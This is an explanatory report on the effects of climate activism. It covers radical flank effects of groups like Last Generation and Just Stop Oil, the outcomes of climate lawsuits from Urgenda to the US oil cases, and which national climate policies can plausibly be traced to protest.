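The M25 survey ended ten days after the blockade, too soon to show whether any gain would last. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period in Germany, where Fridays for Future was the moderate group and Last Generation the radical one. The researchers collected 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments from four left-leaning and four right-leaning outlets. A language model rated how favourable each text was to Fridays for Future, and its ratings of a sample agreed well with those of human coders.

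The researchers then measured how these ratings changed when outlets had run more articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days. For comparison, they did the same for articles about Fridays for Future itself. The table shows the change in the odds of a more favourable text for every ten additional articles.

| Text | After more coverage of Last Generation | After more coverage of Fridays for Future |
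|---|---|---|
| News articles | No clear change | Down |
| Comments, left-leaning outlets | Up 7% | Down 10% |
| Comments, right-leaning outlets | Down 5% | Up 4% |

These are small movements. If 40 of every 100 comments were favourable, a 7% rise in the odds would make it about 42.

News articles became less favourable to Fridays for Future after heavy coverage of the group, perhaps because journalists had tired of it. They did not become more favourable after coverage of Last Generation, but the odds of a more favourable article were still 20% higher than after the same amount of coverage of Fridays for Future. Mayrhofer and colleagues call this difference a positive radical flank effect, although it exists only relative to the decline that followed coverage of Fridays for Future.

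The comments fit the idea that a radical group makes a moderate one look better by contrast to some people and harms its reputation with others. Readers of left-leaning outlets wrote more warmly about Fridays for Future after reports on Last Generation, while readers of right-leaning outlets wrote more coldly. However, commenters are an unusual group. Even in left-leaning outlets, 60% of comments were unfavourable to Fridays for Future, and some may have come from coordinated or automated accounts. Articles about roadblocks may also attract different commenters than articles about school strikes, so the average tone could change without anyone changing their mind.

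The short-term gains did not build up. In news articles, cumulative coverage of Last Generation had no more effect than cumulative coverage of Fridays for Future. In left-leaning comments, the odds of a favourable view rose by 14% for every 100 articles about Fridays for Future but by only 7% for every 100 about Last Generation.

Mayrhofer and colleagues found no lasting harm specific to Last Generation in right-leaning comments, but their definition of harm may exclude some. After Last Generation appeared, the odds that a right-leaning comment about Fridays for Future was favourable fell by roughly two-fifths. The researchers did not count this drop because they were looking for a change in the trend, and the trend stayed the same afterwards. A sudden fall is what one would expect if Last Generation had damaged Fridays for Future's reputation, but other events at about the same time could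 also have caused it.

### When the effect turns negative

Chamberlain and Madsen reviewed the research on radical flank effects in 2025. According to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, they found that radical groups usually either raised or lowered support for moderates, and that many studies found an increase. Studies that find no change may, however, be harder to publish. Moderates could benefit even when the radicals were unpopular, as long as people found the radicals' concerns understandable and didn't think they had crossed a moral line.

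Chamberlain and Madsen conclude that a negative effect on moderate groups "seems more likely" when radicals use violence against people. The experiments give this conclusion little support. The radicals in Simpson and colleagues' study threw stones at cars, but the moderates still gained support. In the British experiment in *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024), which had 485 participants, fictional activists harassed people who showed no interest in their petition, and a security guard was hurt at their demonstration. Support for a peaceful group in the same campaign was half a standard deviation higher than when both groups were peaceful.

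Their American experiment, with 455 people, described a riot and an attack on a mayor's house during a campaign against fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas. Support for the peaceful group rose by 0.16 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant but is about the size of the effect in Simpson and colleagues' experiments. With about 150 readers per version, a real effect of that size could easily have gone undetected. The violent group did lose support when a peaceful one was described alongside it.

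Evidence from real events is less favourable to violence. Dasch and colleagues cite a study by Farrer and Klein in which Green parties won fewer votes where environmental sabotage had taken place nearby, and another in which a riot in Barcelona reduced support for the movement against austerity. Chenoweth and Schock examined 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to bring down a government or win independence. Armed groups fighting at the same time did not make these campaigns more likely to succeed. They were associated with lower turnout at peaceful protests, which was itself associated with a lower chance of success. These campaigns were very different from climate protests, but the result suggests that experiments might miss the harm because respondents who read about a riot don't then experience a police crackdown or decide that the next march is too dangerous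 to attend.

It is uncertain whether nonviolent roadblocks ever provoke the same reaction as violence. Hendrik Meyer, who studies German protest coverage, told the University of Hamburg that blocking cars may offend Germans much as violence offends people elsewhere. This might explain the reaction in right-leaning comments, but nobody has tested it directly.

Moderates may be able to influence whether radicals help or harm them. Chenoweth and Schock report that moderate organisations in the American anti-abortion movement could benefit from other groups' extreme rhetoric, but had to distance themselves once those groups turned violent. Simpson and colleagues expect public distancing to strengthen the contrast between moderates and radicals, and expect opponents to weaken it if they can persuade people that the two groups are really one.

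### Whether moderates win more policy

None of the climate studies shows that a radical group helped moderate groups win more policy changes. Simpson and colleagues' participants became more willing to support the moderate group Global Warming Warning, but no more supportive of climate policies. In the M25 survey, too, growing awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies.

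The closest evidence comes from other movements. Haines argued that radical protest helped moderates win the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, because Congress passed them during a racial crisis and both laws met old demands of the NAACP and the National Urban League. The timing fits, but the laws also followed years of lobbying and mass nonviolent protest. *Are You One of Those Women?* (McCammon, Bergner and Arch, 2015) gives a more detailed account of women's organisations in Texas, which campaigned from the late 1950s to the early 1970s to add equal legal rights to the state constitution. One group publicly distanced itself from another to win over politicians, and the researchers conclude that this conflict helped the campaign succeed. The study is careful but covers only one successful campaign, so it can't show how often such conflicts end in failure.

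In a broader comparison, the sociologist William Gamson took a random sample of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945 and found that those with more militant rivals working for the same interests were no more likely to succeed. Chenoweth and Schock argue that researchers have often treated money and attention as final results, when a movement can gain both and still lose. Friends of the Earth could likewise gain a few points of support and still lose. If officials do prefer to bargain with moderates, that would show up in their meetings and concessions, but none of the climate studies recorded whether ministers met Friends of the Earth more often, or gave it more of what it wanted, after the M25 reopened.

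## What have climate lawsuits changed?

Climate lawsuits have led some governments to adopt stricter targets and have helped stop a few fossil fuel projects. It is much harder to tell whether they have lowered emissions. No claimant has yet won a final judgment that makes a company cut its emissions or pay for its share of global warming.

The best-known cases are *strategic litigation*, lawsuits brought to change law or policy beyond the case itself. Claimants can gain publicity even when they lose, and the government may not act on a ruling in their favor.

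### How a climate suit works

Claimants must first show that they have standing, which means the right to sue. The rules vary from court to court. Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, could sue on behalf of the whole population. The German Constitutional Court considered only complaints from individuals about their own rights and turned away two associations. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted the claim of an association of older women but not those of four individual women.

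Suing also costs money. *Intergenerational Justice as a Lever to Impact Climate Policies* (Steinkamp, 2023) reports that established environmental organisations sponsored the German complaints. One claimant said that Greenpeace and Germanwatch had covered everything. Few young people could bring a case like this without such a backer, whereas anybody can join a school strike.

Claimants then need to identify a legal duty that the defendant has broken. Human rights treaties from the last century don't mention the climate, so judges have to work out what the treaties require on it. *Climate Constitutionalisation in Europe* (Eckes, 2025) describes how European courts do this. They start from a binding right, such as the right to life, and use climate science to show that warming threatens it. They then decide how much the state must do by looking at its promises in international agreements,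 even if those promises are not enforceable on their own.

If the claimants win, the court may set a minimum emissions cut, give parliament a deadline to write a better law, cancel a permit or award damages. Sometimes it only declares that the state has broken the law. Judges usually leave the choice of measures to elected politicians, and some refuse to hear such cases because they consider climate policy a political matter.

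Enforcement of a ruling depends largely on the government that lost the case. If officials ignore a deadline, a national court can set a new one. The Committee of Ministers, made up of government representatives, supervises compliance with European Court of Human Rights judgments, mostly through dialogue and political pressure.

The table follows seven cases from the court's decision to policy and emissions.

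| Case | In court | Law or policy afterwards | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgenda, Netherlands | Won, final in 2019 | A coal plant closed and a €3 billion package | About 25% below 1990 in 2020, helped by the pandemic |
| German constitutional complaints | Partly won, 2021 | 2030 target raised from 55% to 65% | Lower since, but nobody has isolated the ruling's effect |
| Held v. Montana, United States | Won in 2023, upheld in 2024 | State agencies can again consider emissions | No measured effect |
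| KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland | Won, 2024 | Government said existing policy was enough | No measured effect |
| Milieudefensie v. Shell, Netherlands | Won in 2021, overturned in 2024 | No order in force | No measured effect |
| Lliuya v. RWE, Germany | Lost, 2025 | None | No measured effect |
| International Court of Justice opinion | Non-binding, 2025 | UN resolution and citations by other courts | No measured effect |

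### Urgenda: a number and a deadline

In 2015, Urgenda became the first to win a case of this kind. Dutch courts at all three levels ordered the state to cut emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by 2020. The Supreme Court confirmed the order in December 2019, only a year before the deadline.

Columbia Law School's *Defining Success in Climate Litigation* lists the steps the government took after the order: the immediate closure of one coal-fired power station, a pledge to scale down the others by 75%, and a €3 billion package based largely on Urgenda's own list of 54 measures. These steps match the order so closely in timing and content that the case very probably caused much of the change in policy.

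The effect on emissions is less certain. Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25% below the 1990 level, roughly what the courts had ordered, but the pandemic reduced traffic and industrial activity that year. Closing a coal plant lowers a country's own emissions, although plants abroad may replace some of the electricity. In 2022, after Russia cut gas supplies, the Dutch government also lifted a limit on coal power that it had introduced to comply with the ruling.

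### The German ruling and the law that followed

Germany's 2019 climate law required emissions to fall 55% from 1990 levels by 2030 and aimed for carbon neutrality by 2050. Four sets of complainants argued that this was too little. They calculated that if Germany followed the law until 2030, it would have less than one gigatonne of carbon dioxide left to emit in line with the Paris Agreement. That is under two years of emissions at the 2020 rate.

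The complainants mainly argued that the state had failed to protect their lives, health and property. The court did not accept this, but it found that the law left so much of the emissions reduction until after 2030 that the government would later have to restrict people's freedom drastically, since almost everything people do still causes emissions. The young complainants would have to live under those restrictions, so the law already violated their own rights. The court did not recognise unborn people as claimants.

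The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set out how emissions would fall after 2030. It did not rule that the 2030 target itself was unconstitutional. But the ruling came five months before a general election in which climate policy was a leading issue, and the government announced a new law almost at once. By the end of June 2021, parliament had raised the 2030 target to 65% and brought the date for carbon neutrality forward to 2045.

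The speed of this change is good evidence that the ruling mattered. However, EU leaders had agreed a stricter target for the whole Union the previous December, so Germany would soon have had to raise its own. The ruling probably brought the change forward and may have made it larger.

A stricter target does not guarantee lower emissions. German emissions have fallen since 2021, but high gas prices, weak industrial production and new wind and solar plants all contributed, and no study has isolated the ruling's effect. In 2024, parliament kept the overall targets but dropped a rule requiring ministries to act immediately when their sector, such as transport, missed its annual limit. Columbia Law School reports that campaigners have also used the ruling to challenge individual roads and other projects, with limited success.

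### How the school strikes prepared the German case

Steinkamp interviewed six people involved in the German complaints: two claimants, two lawyers and two representatives of environmental organisations. All six were surprised to win. One organisation had written press releases in advance, including one headed "rejected without justification". A Greenpeace campaigner said the aim had been to build political pressure around the lawsuit, never to win it.

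The strikes gave the organisations a public argument to use. Fridays for Future had spent two years saying that older people were leaving the burdens of climate change to the young, and the organisations said much the same in their legal complaints. They also recruited claimants from the movement. Greenpeace asked Luisa Neubauer, the best-known German striker, to join its case. Her name came first on the list of claimants, and people often call the ruling *Neubauer v. Germany*.

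The environmental group BUND started its case in 2018, before the movement had become large in Germany, and its lawyer said he had worked out the argument long before that. The strikes therefore can't explain the idea of suing, but they may explain why three more complaints followed in 2020 and why so many journalists reported on them.

It is less clear whether the strikes influenced the judges. The Greenpeace lawyer thought the ruling would have been impossible without the public mood the strikes had created, while the organisations' representatives thought the court had decided independently of the public debate. None of them had witnessed the judges' deliberations. An effect on politicians is more plausible, because a government about to face voters worried about the climate had good reason to accept the ruling quickly.

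### Why Switzerland resisted

In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by failing to take effective measures against climate change. It also found that Swiss courts had not given the association that brought the case a fair chance to argue it. The court said Switzerland must set measurable limits on its emissions, for example through a national carbon budget, but did not specify how strict these should be.

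The right-wing Swiss People's Party, the largest in parliament, called the ruling unacceptable and wanted Switzerland to leave the Council of Europe, which the court belongs to. Both chambers of parliament urged the government not to implement the judgment, saying Switzerland was already doing enough. In August 2024 the government reaffirmed its support for the European human rights system, but argued that its revised law for 2025 to 2030 already met the court's concerns.

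Swiss environmental groups objected, and several sent their own assessments to the Committee of Ministers. In March 2025 the committee concluded that Switzerland had not yet complied and still needed a quantified framework for its emissions. It did not settle whether the framework had to reflect the country's fair share of the global effort. Columbia Law School treats the episode as a sign that supervision and campaigning can turn a declaration into effective enforcement. That overstates what had happened by then, because the government had softened its tone but had not changed its targets.

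The German and Swiss rulings made similar criticisms, but politicians responded very differently, partly because of which court had ruled. Germans are used to their own Constitutional Court striking down laws, and they trust it more than parties or parliament. Swiss judges can't strike down federal laws, and voters often decide such questions in referendums. Voters had rejected one climate law in 2021 and approved another in 2023. Opponents of the judgment could therefore present it as foreign judges overruling the people.

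The political timing also differed. When the German court ruled, parties were competing for voters who cared about the climate, and the school strikes had made young people's rights a familiar subject. The Swiss ruling came when climate policy faced more opposition across Europe. The German court also asked for dates and percentages for emissions cuts after 2030, which parliament could easily supply.

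All of these explanations fit, but comparing only two countries can't show which mattered most. German acceptance has also been incomplete, since Germany weakened the law in 2024.

### Montana and the International Court of Justice

In *Held v. Montana*, sixteen young people won a famous but narrow victory against the US state of Montana, whose constitution guarantees a "clean and healthful environment". State law barred agencies from considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed the environmental effects of new projects. A judge ruled in 2023 that the ban violated the constitution, and the state's Supreme Court agreed in December 2024. Officials can now consider emissions, but the ruling does not require them to reject a coal mine or set a state emissions target. Legislators amended the review law in 2025.

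The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, has a much wider reach, but its advisory opinions don't directly bind anyone. In July 2025 it advised that governments have legal duties to cut emissions, follow the science and regulate private companies. In May 2026 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution welcoming the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among those voting against it. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to report on ways to improve compliance.

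Other courts have already used the opinion. In January 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the Netherlands had violated the rights of people on Bonaire, a Dutch Caribbean island. It ordered the state to align its emissions policy with international standards and to protect the island with an adaptation plan by 2030. The government has appealed. *Global Trends in Climate Litigation* (Setzer and Higham, 2026), the annual count published by the London School of Economics (LSE), cautions that judges often cite such opinions to support conclusions they could have reached from national or European law. The Bonaire court, for example, also relied on the Swiss ruling.

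### Suits against companies

In 2021 the Dutch group Milieudefensie won a court order requiring Shell to cut its emissions by 45% between 2019 and 2030, including those from the fuel its customers burn. An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. The appeal court agreed that Shell has a duty to limit climate change, but found too little scientific agreement on what percentage a single company should cut. Milieudefensie has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court.

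Milieudefensie has also brought a new case, which asks a court to decide a point the appeal judges left open when they ruled against the group. The judges wrote that Shell's planned investments in new oil and gas fields might conflict with its duty, but that they did not have to decide this.

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, sued the German energy company RWE over the flood risk from a lake above his town, which is fed by a melting glacier. He wanted RWE to pay 0.47% of the cost of flood protection, matching its estimated share of historical industrial emissions. A German court dismissed the claim in May 2025 because the risk to his house was too low, but the judges accepted that a company could in principle be liable for climate harm in a distant country. Farmers in Pakistan have since sued RWE and the cement maker Heidelberg Materials over floods in 2022. Their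 damage has already happened, so they don't have to prove a future risk.

Since 2020, courts have allowed half of 30 comparable cases against companies to go ahead, according to Setzer and Higham. Italy's highest court allowed a case against the oil company ENI, and a Swiss court accepted one by Indonesian islanders against the cement maker Holcim. But in March 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed claims that BMW and Mercedes must stop selling new petrol and diesel cars after 2030. The judges said that only the legislature could set a carbon budget for a company.

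Claimants win more often when they ask for less. They have won more than 65% of decided cases about misleading environmental claims. In October 2025, a Paris court found that TotalEnergies had misled consumers by advertising its goal of carbon neutrality while expanding oil and gas production. Such a ruling can change a company's public claims without affecting how much oil it sells.

### The American oil cases

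American cities and states have filed more than 30 suits against oil companies over the past decade. Many accuse the companies of hiding what they knew about climate change, and demand money for damage such as flooding. The companies have spent much of that time arguing that state courts should not hear the cases, because federal law governs emissions.

The US Supreme Court declined to consider that argument in January 2025, in a case from Honolulu. It later agreed to hear a similar appeal in a suit by the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, after the Trump administration filed a brief supporting the companies. *Supreme Court to weigh energy companies' bid to end Boulder climate-change lawsuit* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Exxon Mobil and Suncor Energy want the justices to block the suit. The court heard arguments on 5 October 2026, and its decision could determine whether more than two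 dozen similar claims go ahead, according to Kusnetz's *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (2026).

The appeal has already delayed some of the other suits. A win for the companies might not end all of them, since some rely much more than others on claims of deception. New laws could also block climate suits. Republicans in Congress have proposed a law to block climate claims against fossil fuel companies, New Zealand's government has announced plans to shield companies from climate liability, and the state of Bavaria has proposed something similar for Germany.

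### What a lawsuit does to a share price

Even an unsuccessful suit can cost a company money if investors think it might succeed. Setzer and Higham cite research by Sato and colleagues, who examined 108 climate lawsuits filed between 2005 and 2021 against 98 companies listed in the United States and Europe. They compared the company's share price in the days around each filing or ruling with the price expected from movements in the wider market.

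A new climate lawsuit or an unfavourable ruling lowered a company's value by 0.41% on average. The largest fossil fuel and cement producers lost more, with average falls of 0.57% after a filing and 1.50% after an unfavourable ruling. For a producer worth €100 billion, that would be €570 million and €1.5 billion.

Oil shares often move by more than 1% in a day, so researchers can detect such an effect only by averaging over many cases. Few courts had ruled against these large producers by 2021, so the 1.50% figure is less reliable than the others. The method could also understate the effect, because investors who expect a ruling will already have sold some of their shares.

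A lower share price could cut emissions only indirectly, if managers drop projects that might attract lawsuits or banks charge more to finance them. Other researchers cited by Setzer and Higham found that victories against governments raised the share prices of renewable energy companies and lowered those of coal companies. Investors apparently expected such rulings to lead to real policies, but the price changes don't show whether they did.

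### How often claimants win, and what happens next

Claimants filed 249 new climate cases in 2025, up from 226 the year before, according to Setzer and Higham. The total since 1986 is now more than 3,600 in 62 countries, including 2,078 in the United States. Most cases are much less ambitious than Urgenda's. Some are planning disputes, and about 12% of the 2025 cases tried to prevent or weaken climate action.

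That share is far below the 27% of new cases that aimed to resist, reshape or delay climate policy in 2024, according to Eco-Business' *Climate change in court*, but the two figures are not comparable because the researchers changed their categories. They now count separately the cases that object to how a climate policy works rather than to having one, such as a suit by an Indigenous community over a wind farm.

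In the United States, many claimants are now suing to keep existing climate rules and funding. Suits against their cancellation made up about 20% of American climate cases filed in 2025, compared with 13% during the first Trump administration, according to LSE (2026). Winning such a case leaves policy unchanged, so a study that counted only new laws would miss the effect of these wins.

The famous victories are in the minority. Of 49 cases about a government's overall climate policy that have reached a country's highest court, 18 ended well for climate action. Claimants do better across all climate cases against governments, where more than half of the decisions by highest courts have been favourable.

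Winning a climate lawsuit often starts another long dispute. In August 2024, South Korea's Constitutional Court ordered parliament to set emissions targets for 2031 to 2049 by the end of February 2026. Parliament missed the deadline, partly because of turmoil after the president's impeachment. Meanwhile, the government adopted a target of cutting emissions by 53 to 61% between 2018 and 2035. A lawyer for the young claimants believes this target would have been weaker without the ruling, which is plausible but comes from someone on the winning side.

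New York already had a strict climate law, which required the state's environmental agency to issue rules by January 2024 for cutting emissions 40% by 2030. The agency missed the deadline, and environmental groups sued and won. The agency appealed, which suspended the court's order, and the governor began lobbying to soften the targets, which legislators can still change despite the ruling.

Rulings on single projects have had the most visible physical results. In *Finch v. Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court ruled that planners must consider the emissions from burning the oil a new well will produce, not just those from drilling for it. Drilling at the Surrey site stopped, several other fossil fuel projects lost their permission for the time being, and developers abandoned a planned coal mine in Cumbria. This keeps some fuel in the ground in Britain, but buyers may get fuel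 elsewhere, so global fuel use probably falls by less than that amount. The same principle could also delay low-carbon power projects through lengthy assessments, so a British government review has recommended exempting them.

### Do rulings change what people think?

A ruling might also help climate policy by persuading the public. Schönhage, Wieland and colleagues tested this with a survey experiment in *Can the court bridge the gap?* (2024). In November and December 2022, they asked 6,319 Germans to rate their support for a carbon tax from 1 to 5.

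Before answering, some respondents read that the tax would weigh more heavily on people with low incomes. Others read that it would mainly benefit younger and future generations, some read both statements, and some read neither. Half of each group also read that the Constitutional Court had obliged the state to do more about climate change, which made eight groups of about 790 people each.

Average support among people who read neither statement was 2.96, almost exactly the middle of the scale. The statement about low incomes had the largest effect, reducing support. The statement about future generations raised support slightly, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. Support was still lower among people who read both statements than among those who read neither.

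The researchers estimate that reading about the ruling raised support by about seven percentage points among people who had read neither of the other statements. Across all participants, their published regressions imply an average rise of roughly 0.1 points on the five-point scale, or less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Reading about the ruling offset only part of the drop in support caused by the statement about low incomes.

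Surprisingly, among people who had read about the burden on low incomes, news of the ruling significantly raised support only in the right-leaning group, which usually opposes carbon taxes. Support also rose among left-leaning and centrist respondents, though not significantly, and the right-leaning group was small, so this doesn't prove that the ruling affected the groups differently. The safer conclusion is that it did not provoke a backlash on the right.

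The effect was also about the same whether or not people trusted the courts. Schönhage and colleagues had expected trust to matter, and they suggest that a court above party politics may persuade people who distrust politicians. But people who trusted the courts already supported the tax more, so their support had less room to grow. Many respondents must also have known about the ruling for over a year. The text only reminded them of it, and fresh news might have had a larger effect.

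Unlike Swiss voters, participants in this experiment did not hear a politician attack the judges. In *Judicial Influence*, Engst and Schönhage are therefore comparing attitudes before and after real rulings in several European countries. Their preliminary findings suggest that rulings increase climate concern even among people with traditional values, but that the effect shrinks as a society becomes more polarised. If these findings hold up, the German result may be close to the best case.

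A Swiss experiment could provide a harder test. *Preregistration of the project “Perceived legitimacy of court decisions concerning climate change”* (Fesenfeld and Durel, 2024) describes a plan to survey 3,000 to 4,000 Swiss residents a few weeks after the KlimaSeniorinnen judgment. Half would read about the ruling, and all would say whether they thought it fair, whether Switzerland should comply, and how they meant to vote in a referendum on renewable energy that June. The registry entry gives no results. Any effect on voting intentions will be hard to attribute to the ruling alone, because the text about it also mentioned the referendum and described renewable energy as a way to strengthen climate protection, which could itself have influenced how people meant to vote.

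It is also uncertain whether lawsuits persuade people better than cheaper methods do. Luckner, Sekuła and Kovács have designed an experiment to compare a lawsuit with a petition, but its project page reports no findings yet. The Konstanz results hint that lawsuits may be more persuasive, since respondents reacted clearly to the court's ruling and hardly at all to a plain statement about future generations. But those results don't cover lawsuits that are still under way or that the claimants lose.

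## Which policies can be traced to climate protest?

Protest probably sped up several climate policies, but nobody has shown that a major national climate law would have failed without it. The laws most clearly linked to recent climate protests are British laws that restrict protest.

### Four tests

Policies are harder to trace to protests than to court orders. When a court orders a government to cut emissions by a certain date, researchers can compare the order with what the government then did. Protesters' demands are not legally binding, and politicians who give in to them rarely admit it. Four tests help researchers judge how much credit a protest deserves for a policy.

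One test of whether protest led to a policy is timing. Protest can't explain a decision that came first, and many decisions begin long before they are announced, when ministers ask for advice or officials draft a bill. A second test is whether official records, or decision-makers' own accounts, show that the protest influenced them. Praise in a speech is weak evidence, because a minister usually risks nothing by giving it. A third is whether there were other possible causes, such as an election, a scientific report or a jump in energy prices. The last is what would probably have happened without the protest. Often the same policy would have come a year later, or a slightly weaker one would have passed, so protest can matter even when a law would have passed anyway.

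Timing alone is not enough to show that a protest caused a policy. Insulate Britain blocked roads in 2021, and in 2022 Boris Johnson's government drew up plans to insulate thousands of homes. The American environmental news site Grist describes this as the group eventually getting some of what it wanted. But in the meantime gas prices had soared and Russia had invaded Ukraine, which gave governments across Europe a strong reason to save heat even without the protests.

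### Britain's emergency declaration and net-zero law

The House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 1 May 2019, within a week of the end of Extinction Rebellion's occupation of central London. The group's first demand had been that the government tell the truth by declaring an emergency, and Jeremy Corbyn mentioned climate activism when he proposed the motion. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Extinction Rebellion Heats Up UK Climate Ambition (or Rhetoric)* attributes the declaration to the protests, a David Attenborough documentary and Greta Thunberg's speeches together. The institute is an American think tank that opposes most climate regulation. The Commons probably would not have debated the motion that week without the protests, but the motion changed no law.

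Britain's net-zero law has a weaker link to protest. It raised the country's 2050 target from an 80% cut in emissions, compared with 1990, to a cut of at least 100%. *The UK becomes first major economy to set net-zero climate goal* (Evans, 2019) explains that ministers asked their official advisers, the Committee on Climate Change, for a net-zero date after the UN's climate science panel reported in October 2018 on limiting warming to 1.5°C. The request came about two weeks before Extinction Rebellion's launch and months before the first mass school strikes in Britain. The committee recommended 2050 on 2 May 2019, and the prime minister, Theresa May, accepted it on 12 June.

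The committee gave mostly technical reasons. It expected the new target to cost 1 to 2% of national income, the same share Parliament had expected to pay for the 80% target. It also called 2050 the earliest date it could credibly recommend. Extinction Rebellion wanted 2025 and complained in *Will Theresa May leave a legacy or pass down a death sentence?* that waiting until 2050 would push the burden onto the poorest countries.

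The official record contains only slight evidence of protest's influence. In the Commons debate on the net zero target on 24 June, Kemi Badenoch, then a Conservative backbencher, said that many of her constituents, "especially schoolchildren", would be delighted, and then asked about the cost, according to DeSmog's *Kemi Badenoch Claims There Was ‘No Plan’ for Net Zero* (2025). The government also promised a youth steering group to advise it on environmental priorities. Gail Bradbrook, who as a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion was not a neutral judge, gave activists much more credit. She told a committee of MPs that the target was "a testament to the effectiveness of radical campaigning" and thanked the school strikers, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

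Many possible causes of the UK's 2019 plan for net-zero emissions by 2050 emerged at about the same time. University of Manchester's *Net zero emissions by 2050, says UK government* (2019) notes that a year before the announcement there had been no school strikes, no 1.5°C report and no wildfire on Saddleworth Moor, and almost nobody had heard of Extinction Rebellion. Prime Minister Theresa May was about to leave office and wanted a legacy. Darby (2019), in *Britain, home of industrial revolution, plans ‘net-zero’ climate change*, credited technological advances and "social momentum" for the plan's warm reception. Carter and Pearson (2022), in *From Green Crap to Net Zero*, attribute the Conservatives' mixed record on climate to competing political incentives and divisions within the party.

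Without the protests, the committee would probably still have recommended 2050, and a government would probably have adopted the date sooner or later, as several other European countries were doing. The protests may have sped up the decision. May accepted the advice in under six weeks, even though her chancellor, Philip Hammond, had warned in a leaked letter that the target would cost more than £1 trillion. If voters had cared less about the climate, she might have waited for the Treasury's review of the costs. The evidence for this is thin, consisting mainly of dates and opinion polls.

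The agreement between the parties did not last. In March 2025 Badenoch, by then the Conservative leader, disowned the net-zero target (Evans, 2025, *Why Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch is wrong about UK's net-zero goal*). That October she promised to repeal the whole Climate Change Act, which contains the target, if her party wins the next general election (Smith School, Oxford, 2025, *Conservative's plan to scrap net zero target*).

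### Germany's climate package

The German government agreed its climate package on 20 September 2019, the day of the largest school strike. Ministers had spent the night negotiating the package, so that strike came too late to shape it, but earlier strikes may have done so. The government set up a cabinet committee on climate in March, days after the first global strike, and in July the chancellor, Angela Merkel, said that the young protesters had pushed her government to act faster. Her statement is better evidence than most praise from politicians, because she had been criticised for supporting the strikes. When she welcomed them earlier in the year, some members of her own party complained that she was encouraging truancy, Clean Energy Wire reports.

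Germany would have adopted some climate package even without the school strikes. When the governing parties formed their coalition in early 2018, before the strikes began, they promised to pass a law in 2019 to ensure that Germany met its 2030 climate target. EU rules also required Germany to buy emission rights from other countries if it cut emissions too little in transport and heating. The Greens had also just done well in the European election, a result only partly due to the strikes.

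The strikers had less influence on the package's content. The package set a price on carbon dioxide from transport and heating fuels, starting at €10 a tonne in 2021, which Fridays for Future called far too low. The starting price was raised to €25 in December 2019, after the Greens used their votes in the upper house, where the state governments sit. The Greens had joined most of those governments before the strikes began. The strikes' most likely effect was to make it harder for the coalition to delay or weaken its promise.

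The case for crediting activists with Germany's 2020 law on ending coal power is even weaker. *Fighting Fossil Fuels Around the World* attributes the law to a compromise between the state, energy companies, scientists and civil society groups. Climate groups demonstrated against the compromise because they considered its 2038 end date too late.

Germany has since both strengthened and weakened the 2019 measures. Parliament raised the targets in 2021 after the Constitutional Court's ruling and relaxed their enforcement in 2024. Because of the energy crisis, the government also skipped the carbon price increase planned for 2023, but it raised the price to €45 in 2024 and €55 in 2025.

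### Britain's end to new oil and gas licences

Just Stop Oil has the clearest claim of any recent group to have influenced policy. In 2023, about a year after the group launched, Labour adopted its demand for an end to new oil and gas licences, and after winning the July 2024 election the party said it would issue none.

Labour had been moving towards this policy before the group existed. In August 2021 its leader, Keir Starmer, called on the government to block Cambo, a planned oil field off Shetland. Earlier that year the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, had concluded that a path to net zero by 2050 left no need for new oil and gas fields beyond those already approved. Lawful campaigns against Cambo and another field, Rosebank, made the same argument.

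Labour's own statements give little sign that Just Stop Oil influenced the party. Starmer and his shadow chancellor, Rachel Reeves, called the group "pathetic", according to Berglund and colleagues. Politicians would be unlikely to admit to following such an unpopular group, so the lack of an admission is weak evidence either way. Activists told newspapers that they were shaping Labour policy, and the Conservatives emphasised that the green-energy entrepreneur Dale Vince had given money to both Labour and Just Stop Oil. His donations might explain why the two agreed, but he could just as well have funded both because he already agreed with them.

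Berglund and colleagues conclude that nobody can know whether the parties would have acted differently without Just Stop Oil, which may be slightly too cautious. Labour opposed Cambo, so it would probably have promised some limit on new drilling anyway. The group could still have affected how firm that promise was, because the surge in news coverage of licences forced both parties to defend a clear position in public.

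The policy never stopped production from fields with existing licences, and it became less strict in November 2025, when the government said it would also allow some new drilling next to those fields. In 2026 Andy Burnham's talk of more extraction prompted Just Stop Oil to resume campaigning.

### The Dutch motorway blockades

The Dutch branch of Extinction Rebellion won a smaller concession, but the link to its protest is much clearer. From 9 September 2023, its supporters blocked the A12 motorway in The Hague every day and said they would continue until the government ended its fossil fuel subsidies, most of which are tax breaks. Police removed them with water cannon and made thousands of arrests. On 10 October, a majority in parliament asked the government to draw up scenarios for phasing out the subsidies, and the group suspended the blockade the same day.

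Parliament was also under pressure from other sources. Days before the blockade began, Milieudefensie and two research organisations published an estimate that the subsidies were worth at least €37.5 billion a year, and the government's budget papers that month put them at €39.7 to €46.4 billion. Figures that large would have caused an argument even without the blockade. Parties that already wanted to end the subsidies also faced an election in November. But parliament acted during the blockade and on the exact subject of the group's demand, so the protest very probably explains why it voted then rather than months later.

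Parliament's request for scenarios did not abolish any tax breaks. The far-right Party for Freedom came first in the November election, and the coalition it joined in July 2024 extended a temporary cut in fuel duty. By then, Extinction Rebellion had returned to the A12.

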